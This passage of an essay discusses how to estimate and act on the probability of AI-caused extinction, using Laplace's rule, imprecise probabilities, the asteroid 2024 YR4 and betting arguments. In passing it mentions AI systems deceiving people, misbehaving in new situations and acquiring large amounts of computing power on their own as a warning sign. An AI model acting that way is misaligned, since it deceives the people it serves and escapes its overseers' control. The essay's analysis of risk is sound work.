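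The same news can move people's estimates in opposite directions. If a new AI system finds thousands of security flaws in software, one person may see a dangerous weapon and another a powerful tool for defence. The event may also be defined in a way that makes it impossible to confirm. Some people worry about a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", but no finite stretch of history could show that a loss was permanent. Extinction is easier to recognise, at least in principle.

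Critics reply that ordinary evidence does distinguish between rival theories. If the inhabitants of a planet that no meteor had ever hit saw one the size of the Moon heading straight for them, they could work out from physics what would happen, and it would be silly to call their chance of survival unknowable. People who argue about AI likewise appeal to claims about algorithms, economics and politics. We can test many of these claims now, so a patient enough reasoner might resolve the dispute. But the planet's inhabitants already agree on the physics, whereas people arguing about AI disagree about the mechanism itself. No amount of patience or computing power will separate two theories that predict exactly the same observations.

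This answer is correct as mathematics, but it assumes that the theories predict the same observations, which seems too strong. If one theory implies that AI systems trained to behave well will go on doing so in new situations and another implies that they often won't, researchers can test this by experiment. But it is hard to get from the result to a probability of extinction. Suppose you think extinction has a 10% probability if AI systems often misbehave in new situations and 5% if they don't. Even conclusive proof that they often misbehave would raise your probability only to 10%, and you would still have to justify the 10% and the 5%. Cosmos Institute similarly argues that laboratory evidence that AI systems can deceive people is little help in predicting how rival countries will behave.

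One remedy is for both sides to identify warning signs they would expect before a catastrophe and agree in advance whether each sign should raise or lower their estimates. Two people might agree, for example, that an AI system acquiring large amounts of computing power on its own would make extinction more probable. They may never agree on a number, but they can at least revise their estimates in response to the same facts.

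### The weight of evidence

Keynes called the amount of evidence behind a probability its weight. Two probabilities of 1/2 can differ greatly in weight, as with Alexander's fair coin and his coin of unknown bias, and the one with more weight usually changes less when new evidence arrives. Suppose one coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses and nobody has ever tossed the other. Laplace's rule, (s + 1)/(n + 2) for s heads in n tosses, gives both coins a 1/2 probability of heads. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the probability rises to 511/1,012, or 50.5%, for the tested coin and to 11/12, or 92%, for the other.

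A range of probabilities can show the difference. In a simple version, you start as if you had already seen two tosses, without specifying whether they were heads or tails. After s heads in n real tosses, the probability of heads lies between s/(n + 2) and (s + 2)/(n + 2).

| Real tosses | Heads | Range for the next toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% to 100% |
| 10 | 7 | 58% to 75% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 69.9% to 70.1% |

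Philosophers call these imprecise probabilities. The Survey's 0.7 ± 0.1 may be better read this way, as the range of values on which careful models agree. But the range is only as reliable as the set of models used to produce it. If they all share a mistake about how faults release strain, or leave out the catch-all, the true range is wider.

It is useful to report how stable a probability is, but stability isn't a simple measure of how good the evidence is. On 18 February 2025 the evidence about the asteroid 2024 YR4 was excellent and the three centres nearly agreed on the probability of impact, yet a day later it had halved. Two weeks earlier, Farnocchia had shown from simulations that the probability would probably fall below 0.1% but might climb above 20%. The extinction estimates hardly moved when people argued about them, but this may only mean that little of what they heard could settle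 the question.

Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser recommend reporting separately how good the evidence is, how far reasonable people differ, and how much new information is likely to change the estimate. When the asteroid's impact probability peaked, the evidence was very good and reasonable people hardly differed, but new information was likely to change the estimate a great deal within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the evidence behind AI extinction estimates is poor and that reasonable people differ widely about them.

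### Doesn't a decision need a number?

Many Bayesians object to giving a range of probabilities instead of a single value. They argue that a government has to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. Whatever it decides, it acts as if the probability had some value, so it may as well state that value.

A decision usually reveals less than this. Suppose a measure costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £100 million if the event happened. Judged by average cost alone, it is worth buying if the probability is above 1%. A government can therefore buy it without deciding whether the probability is 2% or 12%. People can also get a better estimate before deciding. The space agencies chose not to start planning a mission to deflect the asteroid 2024 YR4 while telescopes could still see it. Borzych reports that they waited because they expected to know much more by May and would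 lose little time.

The philosopher Adam Elga gives a sharper version of the objection. Suppose your range for some event is 10% to 80%. Someone offers you a bet that loses £10 if the event happens and wins £15 if it doesn't. This is a good bet only if the probability is below 60%, so you may turn it down. They then offer a second bet that wins £15 if the event happens and loses £10 if it doesn't. This is a good bet only if the probability is above 40%, so you may turn it down too. But taking both would have made you £5 for certain, and a person with a single credence would have accepted at least one. The best reply is that someone who knows both bets are coming should judge them together, though this means a range alone isn't a complete guide to action.

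The difficulty is greatest when the range of estimates includes the probability at which the decision changes. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, so we can't tell from them whether to buy a measure that is worth its price only above 1%. Converting the probability into an average number of deaths doesn't remove the uncertainty. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% probability of extinction corresponds to an average of 80 million deaths and a 0.01% probability to 800,000, but neither figure is better supported than the probability used to calculate it.

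Cosmos Institute answers that governments already prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. They can fund several approaches at once, start with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and decide in advance which observable harms would make them do more. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk from AI were negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development. One of their readers objected that when nobody knows the risk, policies should also make sense if it is high, and that it is hard to be confident that restrictions would be a mistake.

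Another reader pointed out that the probability of a catastrophe depends on what people do about it. If we were sure to deflect any large asteroid, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but we would still have to do the deflecting. A government therefore needs to know how much a policy would change the probability, which it can't learn from a single figure for the risk of extinction. Engineers can calculate how far a push of a given size would move an asteroid, but people who disagree about the overall risk from AI often disagree just as much about which policies would reduce it.
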